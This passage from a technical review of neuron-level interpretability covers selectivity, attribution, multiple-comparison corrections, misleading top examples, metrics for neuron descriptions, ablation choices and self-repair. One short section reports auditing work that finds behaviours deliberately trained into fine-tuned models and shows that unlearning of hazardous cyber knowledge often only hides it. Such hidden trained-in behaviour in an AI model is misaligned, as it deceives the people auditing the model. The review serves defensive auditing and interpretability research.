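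Selectivity did predict the largest drop in any one class. That drop is the most extreme of 365 numbers, each based on 200 pictures, so chance alone can make it large. If removing a unit changed 5% of answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, purely by chance, the worst-hit class would still typically lose 6 or 7 percentage points. But Zhou and colleagues ran the same test on randomly rotated axes, which are subject to the same effect, and the worst-hit class lost less. So the network's own units were more specialised than arbitrary directions.

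Ablation can't show whether a network needed selective units in the first place, because training may have built the rest of the network around them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training, by adding a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%, and reducing it to 0.12 left accuracy unchanged. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive α. Discouraging selectivity also made the most selective weighted sum of units less selective, so the networks hadn't simply moved the class information onto other axes.

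These findings are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, because a network that could have learned to manage without a bed detector may still rely on the one it has. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) found in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* that the importance of selective units also depends on the layer. In the early and middle layers of a larger network, selective units appeared during the first few passes through the data and mattered most then. Suppressing them from the start harmed the network, but suppressing them from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. After training, removing selective units from these layers did less damage than removing random units, whereas in the last group of layers it did more. A high selectivity score is therefore a better guide to candidates near the output, at least for overall accuracy. In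 earlier layers, it may only identify units left over from the start of training.

### Gradient times activation difference

A more direct approach starts from the output. Suppose a model answers "Austin" to a question about Texas and "Sacramento" to the same question about California. One could patch each neuron in turn from the California run into the Texas run and record how much the logit of "Sacramento" rises. For a model with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, the size of Llama 3.1 8B, that takes 458,752 patched runs. The gradient approximation estimates all of these effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes the gradients:

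estimated effect = (value in the California run − value in the Texas run) × gradient in the Texas run

This discards neurons whose activations differ between the prompts but don't affect the answer, and neurons that could affect the answer but have the same activation in both runs.

The estimate treats the rest of the network as linear, so it is reliable only for small changes. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(a − 3), where a is the value of the neuron under study, and a is 0 in the first run and 5 in the second. The gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but patching raises the later neuron from 0 to 2. A ranking by the estimate would miss the neuron under study. Averaging the gradient over the values between 0 and 5 gives the correct effect in this case. The gradient is 0 when a is below 3 and 1 when a is above 3, so it averages 0.4, and 0.4 × 5 = 2.

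Averaging over one neuron's range doesn't help when neurons interact. If the output depends on the product of two neurons that are both 0 in the first run and 1 in the second, each has a gradient of zero and patching either alone changes nothing, but patching both changes the output by 1. For similar reasons, the estimates for a large group of neurons may not add up to the effect of patching the whole group.

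Even when the estimates are accurate, a large effect from the top-ranked units doesn't show that they are specialised, because the ranking selected them for having large effects. Suppose a layer has 10,000 units whose activation differences and gradients are unrelated random numbers with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The 100 largest products add up to about 390, while the products for 100 randomly chosen units typically add up to about 10 or −10. The top-ranked units therefore have roughly 39 times the effect, although no unit in this layer is specialised.

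Comparing top-ranked neurons with random ones therefore can't establish that a behaviour is concentrated in a few neurons. A fairer comparison is to apply the same random rotation to the activations and the gradients, then rank the new axes by the same product. Rotation leaves the sum of all the products unchanged, so only the way that sum is spread across the axes can differ. If the top 100 neurons account for much more of the total than the top 100 rotated axes, the neurons are special compared with random directions. One should also choose the neurons on some pairs of prompts and measure their effect on others, since a neuron that matters for Texas and California may do nothing for Ohio and Georgia.

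### The cost of searching

The p-value of a test is the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no connection. A researcher who tests a single neuron for a connection to a concept and gets a p-value below 0.001 has fairly good evidence. But if the researcher tests every neuron in a model with 458,752 of them, about 459 would pass even if none had anything to do with the concept. Testing 100 concepts this way gives nearly 46 million chances to get a p-value that low by chance alone.

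With 100 labelled texts and neurons that vary independently, the strongest of these false hits would have a correlation of around 0.45 with meaningless labels. On 100 new texts, the same neuron's correlation would be close to zero, so researchers should select candidates on one set of data and test them on another. If the first set narrows the search to 20 neurons, the second test has to correct for only 20 comparisons. The two sets should also contain different words where possible, because a neuron that responds to one frequent word will otherwise pass both tests.

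Without separate data, one can use a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so keeping the risk of any false hit to 5% requires a p-value below 0.05 / 458,752, or about one in nine million. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and aims to keep false hits to 5% of the neurons accepted. If it accepts 1,000 neurons, for example, the cutoff is 0.05 × 1,000 / 458,752, or about 0.0001.

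A neuron can pass a corrected significance test and still be a poor detector. With 10,000 texts, a correlation of 0.053 passes the Bonferroni threshold, although it explains only 0.3% of the variance. Researchers therefore have to report the effect size along with the p-value.

Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, applied a correction of this kind to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They searched 2,304 coordinates, which they call neurons, for ones that tracked a particular type of diagnosis in hospital records. For each of four prediction tasks they picked the coordinate with the best combination of strength and specificity, and only two of the four remained significant after the correction. One that failed was more strongly related to transport accidents than any other coordinate in the model, but some coordinate has to rank first for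 every diagnosis, so ranking first is no evidence by itself. Even the most specific coordinate scored 0.73 out of 1, and they concluded that none responded almost exclusively to one concept. Their p-values also assume that coordinates and diagnoses are independent of one another, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

Shuffling the labels avoids that assumption. One assigns the labels to the texts at random, repeats the whole search and records the score of the best unit. After doing this many times,

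p = (1 + number of shuffles whose best unit does at least as well as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 999 shuffles of the labels, a unit that scores higher than the best unit in every shuffle has a p-value of 0.001. This already accounts for the number of units searched and the correlations between them. If several texts come from the same document, their labels should move together in each shuffle, or the test will treat the texts as more independent than they are.

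### Searching where there is nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that didn't correct for multiple comparisons found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on a BERT model with random weights. The model had learned nothing, but an uncorrected search over directions in its layers still found some that correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences.

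A correction for multiple comparisons removes those hits. A probe on the random network also predicted sentiment better than chance, and the correction doesn't remove that result. This can happen because a random transformer still gives different words different vectors, and words such as "awful" are a clue to sentiment. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recall that many early probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones.

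Shuffled labels can't expose this, because the connection between words and sentiment is real. Other comparisons, or null models, are needed for other explanations:

| Repeat the search on | What the change destroys | What it means if the result is as good as before |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between texts and concept | The search could have found it by chance |
| Rotated axes | The alignment with single units | The layer may represent the concept, but the chosen unit isn't special |
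| An untrained network | Everything the model learned | The words or the architecture are enough to explain it |

Automatic descriptions can fail the last of these tests. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. A language model described each learned feature, then used the description to judge which marked tokens activated it. The scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model, but the randomised versions scored lower in the smallest.

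The descriptions of the random models' features may well have been accurate. Those features were easy to describe because they tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, which removed even the word's identity, scores fell to nearly chance. A high score therefore shows that a description predicts when a feature is active, but the feature may only reflect which word was in the input.

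One can also randomise the tool rather than the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions that are partly frozen at random values. When probes could use five features for each concept, the partly frozen versions came within 3–8% of the fully trained ones. Picking the best few from many candidates can evidently produce good probes even when training has done little to shape the candidates.

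## Testing what a unit responds to

Once a search has produced a candidate unit, most people run the model on a large collection of text, list the ten or twenty inputs that activate the unit most strongly, and look for what they have in common. This is quick and the result is often striking, but the list covers a tiny fraction of the inputs that activate the unit, and a different collection of text can produce a completely different list.

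### One coordinate, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* when they tried to interpret BERT's last layer. BERT adds a special token to each sentence, and researchers often use that token's final vector as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues listed the sentences with the highest values on single coordinates of this vector.

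For coordinate 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, such as one by Eric Clapton. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940". Those from a set of novels described people taking documents, business cards or walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Each list alone would have supported a confident label, but the three labels are unrelated.

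To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences, without knowing whether a list contained top-activating sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating lists, which came from 25 randomly chosen coordinates, but in only 14% of the random lists. On average, a coordinate had about 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

The patterns in the top sentences were therefore mostly real, but they weren't specific to coordinates. When Bolukbasi and colleagues used 33 random directions instead, both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the lists, as expected if the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. So a clear theme among the top examples is no evidence that a concept is aligned with a coordinate. The experiment didn't test MLP neurons, which there is more reason to expect to be special.

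### How a narrow dataset creates a meaning

Suppose a coordinate has a value of 3.2 for sentences that begin with a date, 3.0 for questions about songs, 2.8 for sentences about people emptying their pockets, and about 0 for almost everything else. Quora questions rarely begin with dates or describe someone's pockets, so the Quora questions with the highest values are all about songs. Merging the datasets wouldn't help, because sentences that begin with a date would fill the top of the list and hide the other two groups. Making a separate list for each dataset is better.

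This can happen even when a coordinate doesn't combine several features. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences in a dataset form clusters. In any direction, some cluster lies furthest out, and the top ten sentences tend to come from it. They look alike because they are neighbours, even if the direction has no meaning elsewhere in the space. With another dataset, a different cluster lies furthest out.

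Bolukbasi and colleagues found support for both parts of this explanation. A simple linear classifier could tell most of the datasets apart from the sentence vectors, so the datasets occupy different regions. The top sentences also resembled close neighbours more in lists where annotators saw a pattern than in lists where they saw none. But the measured overlap was small in both cases (0.026 and 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1), so clustering may not be the whole explanation.

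A few odd sentences also appeared repeatedly. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top sentences for 56 of the 768 coordinates, and the most unusual 1% of questions filled 48% of the places on the lists. Removing these outliers didn't eliminate the illusion. The annotators also contributed to it, since one found patterns in 56% of the lists and another in 92%.

Some patterns held across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily as the value of a coordinate increased. It did for about 27% of word-coordinate pairs in a typical dataset, and for 1.9% in all four datasets at once. A list of top examples from one dataset is a poor way to find these consistent patterns.

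### The base-rate problem

Even a list from a representative dataset can mislead, because a unit can fire on most instances of a rare concept and still fire mostly on other things. Suppose a concept occurs in 1 token in 1,000, and a unit fires on 90% of those tokens and 1% of the others. In a million tokens, it fires on 900 of the 1,000 that contain the concept and 9,990 of the 999,000 that don't. Only 900 of its 10,890 firings, or about 8%, are on the concept.

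The top twenty examples may still all show the concept, if the unit's activations tend to be larger there. The firings might be distributed like this:

| Activation | Firings per million tokens | Firings on the concept | Share on the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 2 to 5 | 900 | 540 | 60% |
| Below 2 | 9,890 | 260 | 3% |
| All | 10,890 | 900 | 8% |

The unit looks like a perfect detector to someone who reads only the top twenty, or even the top hundred, examples. It could still be useful with a higher threshold. With a threshold of 2, 64% of its firings are on the concept, and it fires on 64% of the concept's occurrences. With a threshold of 5, there are no false alarms in this example, but the unit fails to fire on 90% of the concept's occurrences.

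When a neuron is treated as a detector for a concept, its precision is the share of its firings that occur on the concept, and its recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which it fires. Papers that evaluate descriptions of neurons often swap the two terms, because they treat the description as a prediction of when the neuron fires. It helps to check which definitions a paper uses before relying on its numbers.

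### Descriptions written by a language model

Nobody can read examples for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so in 2023 a team at OpenAI led by Steven Bills had GPT-4 do it for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The method has three steps:

1. Explain: GPT-4 reads excerpts that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation of each token, and writes a short description.
2. Simulate: GPT-4 gets the description and some excerpts without the activations, and predicts the activation of each token.
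3. Score: the score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation. Its weakness is the choice of excerpts. Huang and colleagues explain that the score is calculated from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's top activations and five picked at random.

They give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001", half of which is wrong. The five random excerpts can expose the mistake only if at least one contains "2001". If 0.1% of excerpts do, the probability is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the wrong description can get a perfect score.

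Huang and colleagues therefore looked for both kinds of error. They studied 300 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, which only about 0.6% of neurons reached. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each in a sentence, so that they could check whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for phrases that did activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those fitted the description. A manual check found that more than 95% of the test sentences were valid.

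As described earlier, both kinds of error were common. A neuron for "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". One for colours fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta", and it also fired somewhere in a sentence about a woman who opened a bakery. Among these 300 neurons, the correlation between GPT-4's score and the result of the stricter test was −0.1, so a higher score didn't mean a better description. (All the neurons had high scores to begin with, which makes a strong correlation less likely.)

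They also tested groups of neurons with similar descriptions, using a trained probe to combine their activations. F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, rose from 0.60 for one neuron to 0.73 for sixteen. But sixteen randomly chosen neurons reached 0.69, so most of this success came from the probe and hardly any from the descriptions.

A correct description wouldn't show that the model uses the neuron either. The swap test described earlier found no evidence of such use. Huang and colleagues included only questions that the model answered correctly, so an inability to answer them can't explain the result.

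Automatic descriptions have improved since then. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A fine-tuned model with only 8 billion parameters can write such descriptions, and they score about as well as a human expert's on automated measures, though the comparison is only as reliable as those measures.

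### Which scores can be trusted

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 measures of how well a description fits a unit. They start with six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that fires only on pets, meaning the first three. Here is how four descriptions do on three measures:

| Description | Share of firings that fit it | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap (IoU) |
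|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first measure can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the second can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only the overlap, also called intersection over union (IoU), identifies "pet". It divides the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do either.

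A very common check is to ask people whether a neuron's top examples fit its label. This uses only the first measure, so it favours labels that are too broad. For example, the label "text" would get a perfect score for any neuron in a language model.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two general tests. In the missing-labels test, they remove a random half of the concept's labels, as if the description were too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they double the number of labels by adding them to random inputs, as if the description were too broad. A sensible measure's score should fall in both cases. To pass, the score had to drop by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of the neurons, both in real models and in simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

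Only five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC, which summarises the trade-off between precision and recall over all thresholds. Ordinary accuracy failed both tests. The share of firings that fit the description failed the extra-labels test for every neuron, because a firing that fits the description still fits it after labels are added.

The failures occur mainly with rare concepts. Suppose a concept occurs in 1 token in 1,000 and a unit detects it perfectly. If the description covers twice as many tokens as it should, accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.999, because the description and the unit still agree on nearly all the tokens where the concept is absent. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, and correlation to about 0.71.

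The same applies to the unit with 8% precision:

| Measure | Score of the unit |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.0% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of 90% and 99%) | 94.5% |
| Correlation between firing and concept | 0.27 |
| F1 | 0.15 |
| IoU | 0.08 |

All of these describe the same million tokens. A unit that never fired would have an even higher accuracy, 99.9%.

Correlation passes the tests only if the inputs are a fair sample. When Oikarinen and colleagues calculated it from 25 top-activating inputs and 25 random ones, it detected the extra labels for only about 60% of real neurons, compared with nearly all under uniform sampling. The OpenAI score has the same weakness and uses a slightly smaller sample.

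A second experiment used units whose meaning is known, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. A good measure should score the correct description of each unit above the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU 0.81. Correlation scored 0.66 when half of the inputs were the ones that activated the unit most. Cosine similarity is very sensitive to a unit's average activation, so plain correlation on uniformly sampled inputs seems the best default. For very rare concepts, this requires a lot of text, because a small sample may not contain the concept.

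Another popular check is to write new test inputs from the description. Tigges and colleagues report that text written this way activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. That result is hard to get with a description that is simply wrong, but a description that is too narrow can pass. If a neuron fires on all pets and its description mentions only dogs, text about dogs will activate it strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues found that evaluations using only generated inputs generally have this bias.

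Tigges and colleagues also replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron that such a replacement could undo. This test is more demanding because the predicted activations must be the right size wherever the model depends on them.

### Several descriptions for one unit

If a neuron fires on rivers and on tax law, any single description must be either incomplete or vague. The obvious solution is to group the examples before describing them.

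In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) grouped the examples that activate a neuron in GPT-2 Small by why the neuron fired. A neuron multiplies each entry of the incoming vector by a weight and adds up the products, and Foote clustered the examples by how similar their products were. For example, a neuron with weights (1, 1) responds equally to the inputs (3, 0) and (0, 3), but the products are (3, 0) for the first and (0, 3) for the second, so the two inputs go into different groups.

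One neuron's main group of examples was almost 50 times as large as a second group. A random sample of 20 examples would have a 67% chance of missing the second group, and the neuron would then seem to have one meaning.

The clusters can depend on the choice of axes, though. If the example is rotated by 45 degrees, so that the weights become (1.41, 0), the activations stay the same, but both inputs now give the products (3, 0) and the two groups merge. Since the axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary, anyone using this method should check whether the groups remain after a random rotation.

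In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use several language-model agents to describe what a neuron responds to. One writes a long description from texts that strongly activate the neuron, and another breaks it into separate conditions. A clustering step combines similar conditions, and a last agent rewrites each cluster's description over about five rounds, using the description's score on other texts as feedback. They found 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

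Rewriting the descriptions raised their correlation with the actual activations by 0.05 to 0.10. The final correlations were 0.39 to 0.52 for Llama and 0.55 to 0.66 for the other two models. A correlation of 0.5 explains a quarter of the variance, so even the improved descriptions leave most of the variance unexplained.

The number of meanings is less certain than the scores. Rewriting never merges or removes a cluster, so if the second agent splits one idea into three, no later step corrects this. Llama's neurons may really have twice as many meanings, or their first descriptions may just have been longer. The method also starts only from text that strongly activates the neuron, so it can't show what the neuron does at lower activations.

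A set of descriptions also has to pass the same tests as a single one. Five descriptions joined by "or" cover more text than any one of them, so they will match more of the neuron's firings even if they describe the neuron no better. The fair comparison is to score the whole set on ordinary text, including text that doesn't activate the neuron.

### Ranges of activation

Another approach divides a neuron's activations by size. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that different concepts tend to produce activations of different sizes, and it presents NeuronLens, a method that assigns each concept its own range. Changing a neuron only when its activation fell within one concept's range altered that concept effectively and did much less damage to other concepts than switching off the whole neuron.

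Even when a neuron's activation ranges for two concepts barely overlap, the range for one can be a poor detector if the other concept is much more common. Suppose the neuron's activations average 4 for concept A and 2.5 for concept B, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The range from 3.5 to 4.5 contains 68% of the activations for A and only 2.3% of those for B. But if B is 1,000 times as common, only about 3% of the activations in that range come from A. Researchers therefore need to measure which concepts produce activations in a range on ordinary text before using it as a detector.

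### Neurons as detectors of harmful text

The most practical test is to use neurons for a job that other tools already do. In the second part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap used neurons from open models to detect harmful text without any labelled examples. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activated them most, their automatic descriptions, and a readout of what their output vectors contribute to the model's output.

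These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or for similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their advantage over the keyword search suggests that they track something beyond obvious words. It also shows that top examples and automatic descriptions, despite their faults, can be used to find useful neurons, though not to measure how good those neurons are.

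It is less surprising that trained classifiers outperform single neurons. A classifier can combine information from many neurons, and it learns from its training examples to distinguish harmful text from merely unpleasant text. Someone with labelled examples should therefore normally train a classifier. Neurons are more attractive for a new kind of harm that nobody has collected examples of yet, although choosing a threshold and measuring the false alarms still requires some labelled text.

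Shone and Dunlap also found that comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into the model. They looked at models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, too. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped to show how.

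### A minimum set of tests

Before calling a unit a detector of, for example, toxicity, researchers should test it on at least five kinds of input or activation.

Testing on random samples of ordinary text measures the false-alarm rate, which is how often a unit fires when the feature it supposedly detects is absent. Suppose toxicity occurs in 1 token in 1,000 and the neuron fires on 90% of toxic tokens. More than half of its firings are then on toxic tokens only if it fires on fewer than about 0.09% of other tokens. To be 95% confident that the rate is this low, one needs roughly 3,300 non-toxic tokens with no false alarms, or a larger sample if there are any. The tokens should come from different documents, because neighbouring tokens tend to activate the same units. For a coordinate such as dimension 334, testing on random text would also have shown how high its values are on words unrelated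 to the exam subject.

Near misses are inputs that resemble the concept but lack it, such as a court report that quotes an insult, or a programmer's instruction to "kill the process". Tests also need inputs that express the concept without its usual signs, such as a contemptuous remark without any rude words. Random text contains few of either. Tigges and colleagues report 95% accuracy in predicting from a description whether a neuron fires, but they measured how well the neuron's passages could be told apart from random text, which is easier than telling them apart from near misses.

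A neuron may respond to unrelated things that rarely occur in the same kind of text, so the test set should include toxic and harmless text in several languages, as well as code, tables, chat logs and text in capitals. A neuron that fires on English insults but not on Spanish ones may still be useful, but only as a detector of English insults. If it fires on English insults and on all Spanish text, its firing doesn't show that a text is insulting.

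A test needs to sample examples from every part of the unit's activation range and weight each part's result by how often it occurs. In the table above, the shares of firings on the concept were 100%, 60% and 3%. The unweighted average is 54%, but only 8% of all firings were on the concept.

Finally, gated neurons need testing on both positive and negative activations. In the neuron that adds "John", Shone and Dunlap found that only the negative activations occur with the gate open. Someone who collected its highest positive activations would therefore see cases where the neuron does very little. Tests should also record the signs of the gate and the up-projection separately, because the OLMo neuron for "again" clearly tracked the word only when both were negative.

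## Testing what a unit does by ablation, patching and steering

A unit can pass every test of what it responds to and still have no influence on the output, so researchers have to change its value to find out whether the model uses it. Mueller and colleagues start from the philosopher David Lewis's account of causal dependence, in which E depends on C if E would have happened had C happened and would not have happened otherwise. For a supposed toxicity neuron, steering tests the first condition and ablation tests the second. Both can also disturb the model in ways unrelated to toxicity, which makes the results easy to misread.

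### Choosing the replacement value

The result of an ablation depends on the replacement value. If a unit has an average of μ and a variance of σ² on ordinary text, the four common choices change it by different amounts:

| Ablation | Replacement value | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | σ² + μ² |
| Mean | the unit's average, μ | σ² |
| Peak | the unit's most common value, m | σ² + (μ − m)² |
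| Resampled | the unit's value on an unrelated input | 2σ² |

If a unit's activation has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the average squared change is 1 for mean ablation, 2 for resampling and 101 for zero ablation. Removing the unit's average accounts for 100 of that 101. If the unit is never near zero on real text, zeroing it puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, so the behaviour of later layers is poor evidence about the unit's normal role. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B are an extreme case. Setting them to zero destroyed the model's performance, but setting them to their averages did no harm.

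Zero ablation is the right choice for deleting a unit to make the model smaller. Mean ablation measures how much the model loses when the unit stops varying with the input. Peak ablation does the same, but holds the unit at the value it has when nothing relevant is present. For a neuron that is 0 on 99% of tokens and 5 on the rest, the mean is 0.05 and the peak is 0, so the choice between mean and peak hardly matters. It matters more for a coordinate that is −1 for singular nouns and 1 for plural ones. Its mean, 0, is a value it never takes, and its peak would make every noun look singular or every noun look plural. Resampling keeps the unit within its usual range but cuts its connection to the current text.

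Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared all four in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They studied units inside the attention blocks rather than MLP neurons, and ablated a random half of them at once. For resampling, they took values from runs on random characters, random tokens or text generated by another model.

| Ablation of half the attention units | Loss of Mistral 7B | Loss of OPT 1.3B |
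|---|---|---|
| None | 1.89 | 2.24 |
| Peak | 2.35 | 2.93 |
| Mean | 2.43 | 3.09 |
| Zero | 2.49 | 3.19 |
| Resampled | 4.52 to 5.88 | 4.26 to 4.89 |

Peak, mean and zero ablation gave similar results, as expected when most of the units have averages near zero. In Mistral, the gaps between them were about as large as the variation between different random halves. Resampling did far more damage because it changes each unit more and inserts information about a different text, much of it gibberish. The order varies between models. In an image model, the first three methods were indistinguishable, and in RoBERTa, with 90% of units ablated, resampling from random tokens did the least damage to the loss.

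Less damage is better when pruning a model, and there is also a reason to prefer it when testing what a unit does. Any constant removes all the information that the unit carries about the input, so two constants can differ only in their side effects. The constant that does the least damage therefore gives the best estimate of how much the information contributed to the model's performance. This argument doesn't cover resampling, which replaces true information with false information, because a model that can perform well without a signal may still do badly with a misleading one.

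### Damage without meaning

Even a well-chosen ablation can make a unit look more meaningful than it is. Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of units whose removal wrecks a model. They added noise to the embeddings of a 30-token passage, ranked the units by how much their activations changed, and set them to zero in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. In all 21 models they tested, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, between 3 and 45 units were enough:

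| Model | Units set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

Perplexity rose by 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B, although the paper's abstract links that figure to a 72-billion-parameter model. In the larger model it rose about 2,200-fold, which is still a complete collapse.

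Three of the largest models then scored zero on seven benchmarks covering knowledge, science, programming, mathematics and following instructions. One benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The models had evidently stopped producing usable answers, so their scores don't show what they still knew. Qin and colleagues found the same critical units whatever the topic or language of the passage, as one would expect if all processing depends on these units, but not if they detect particular content.

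They also use "neuron" broadly, counting 1.1 billion in the 72-billion-parameter model, which has only about 2.4 million hidden MLP units. Most of the critical neurons are in the component that converts an MLP's output back to the width of the residual stream, so they are probably closer to coordinates than to neurons in the narrow sense.

A single parameter can be just as critical. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, a paper by Apple researchers, found that removing one weight from Llama-7B leaves it unable to produce meaningful text. Removing such a "super weight" can raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, does little harm.

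Removing the super weight probably damages the model by removing a constant that later layers rely on. In Llama 2 7B, the super weight connects neuron 7,890 in an early MLP to coordinate 2,533 of the residual stream, one of the two coordinates with massive activations, and the model works equally well when those activations are held constant. Apple also reports that without super weights, models put much more probability on stopwords, such as "the" and "and". A badly damaged model might fall back on common words whatever had damaged it, so this result doesn't show that the super weight's function is to suppress stopwords.

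### Backups that hide a unit's role

Ablation can also make an important unit look useless. Suppose three units each add 2 to the logit of the correct answer, and the model gives that answer only if the total is at least 3. With all three units the total is 6. Removing any one leaves 4 and the answer stays the same, but removing any two leaves 2 and the answer changes. A researcher who tests the units one at a time and records only the model's answers would conclude that none of them matters.

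Recording logits instead of answers would solve the problem here, because removing any one unit lowers the total by 2. But if a later neuron capped the total at 3, removing one unit would leave the capped value unchanged, and researchers would have to remove several together to discover the units' role.

Twenty candidates form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million combinations in all. It takes less compute to remove the candidates one after another in many random orders and record how much the output changes at each step. In the example, the answer always flips at the second removal, so each unit causes the flip in a third of the orders, which fairly describes three interchangeable units. Qin and colleagues report a similar pattern for their critical units, where removing only one had little effect but removing the whole set caused the collapse.

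Later layers can also change their behaviour when an earlier part is missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts about facts. They compared each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer's own contribution adds to the logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers are free to respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since losing a layer should also harm the layers that depend on it.

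In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 made the one in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Some late MLPs, which normally push the top answer down, also pushed it down less. For middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits. At that rate, ablating a layer that directly adds 2 logits lowers the output by only about 0.6, so the layer looks less than a third as important as it is. The model compensated this way even though it was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and which researchers had suspected was the cause.

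The output can stay the same after an ablation for two reasons, which McGrath and colleagues illustrate with a component that adds x to the output. In the first case, a later component always cancels this by adding −x, so the original contribution never reaches the output, even in normal use. In the second, a backup is inactive while the original works and supplies x only when the original is missing. Only in the second case does the original component contribute to the output in normal use. Inspecting the later components in a normal run distinguishes the two cases.

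Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text. The effect was partial, and the loss of the same head could be almost fully compensated for on one token and hardly at all on another. Sometimes ablating the head made the correct answer more likely. They also found sparse sets of neurons that normally cancel earlier contributions and do so less after an ablation, but these neurons changed from prompt to prompt.

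Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the final normalisation, which has no learned backup. Removing a component usually makes the residual stream shorter. Since normalisation divides by the length, everything that remains gets larger:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

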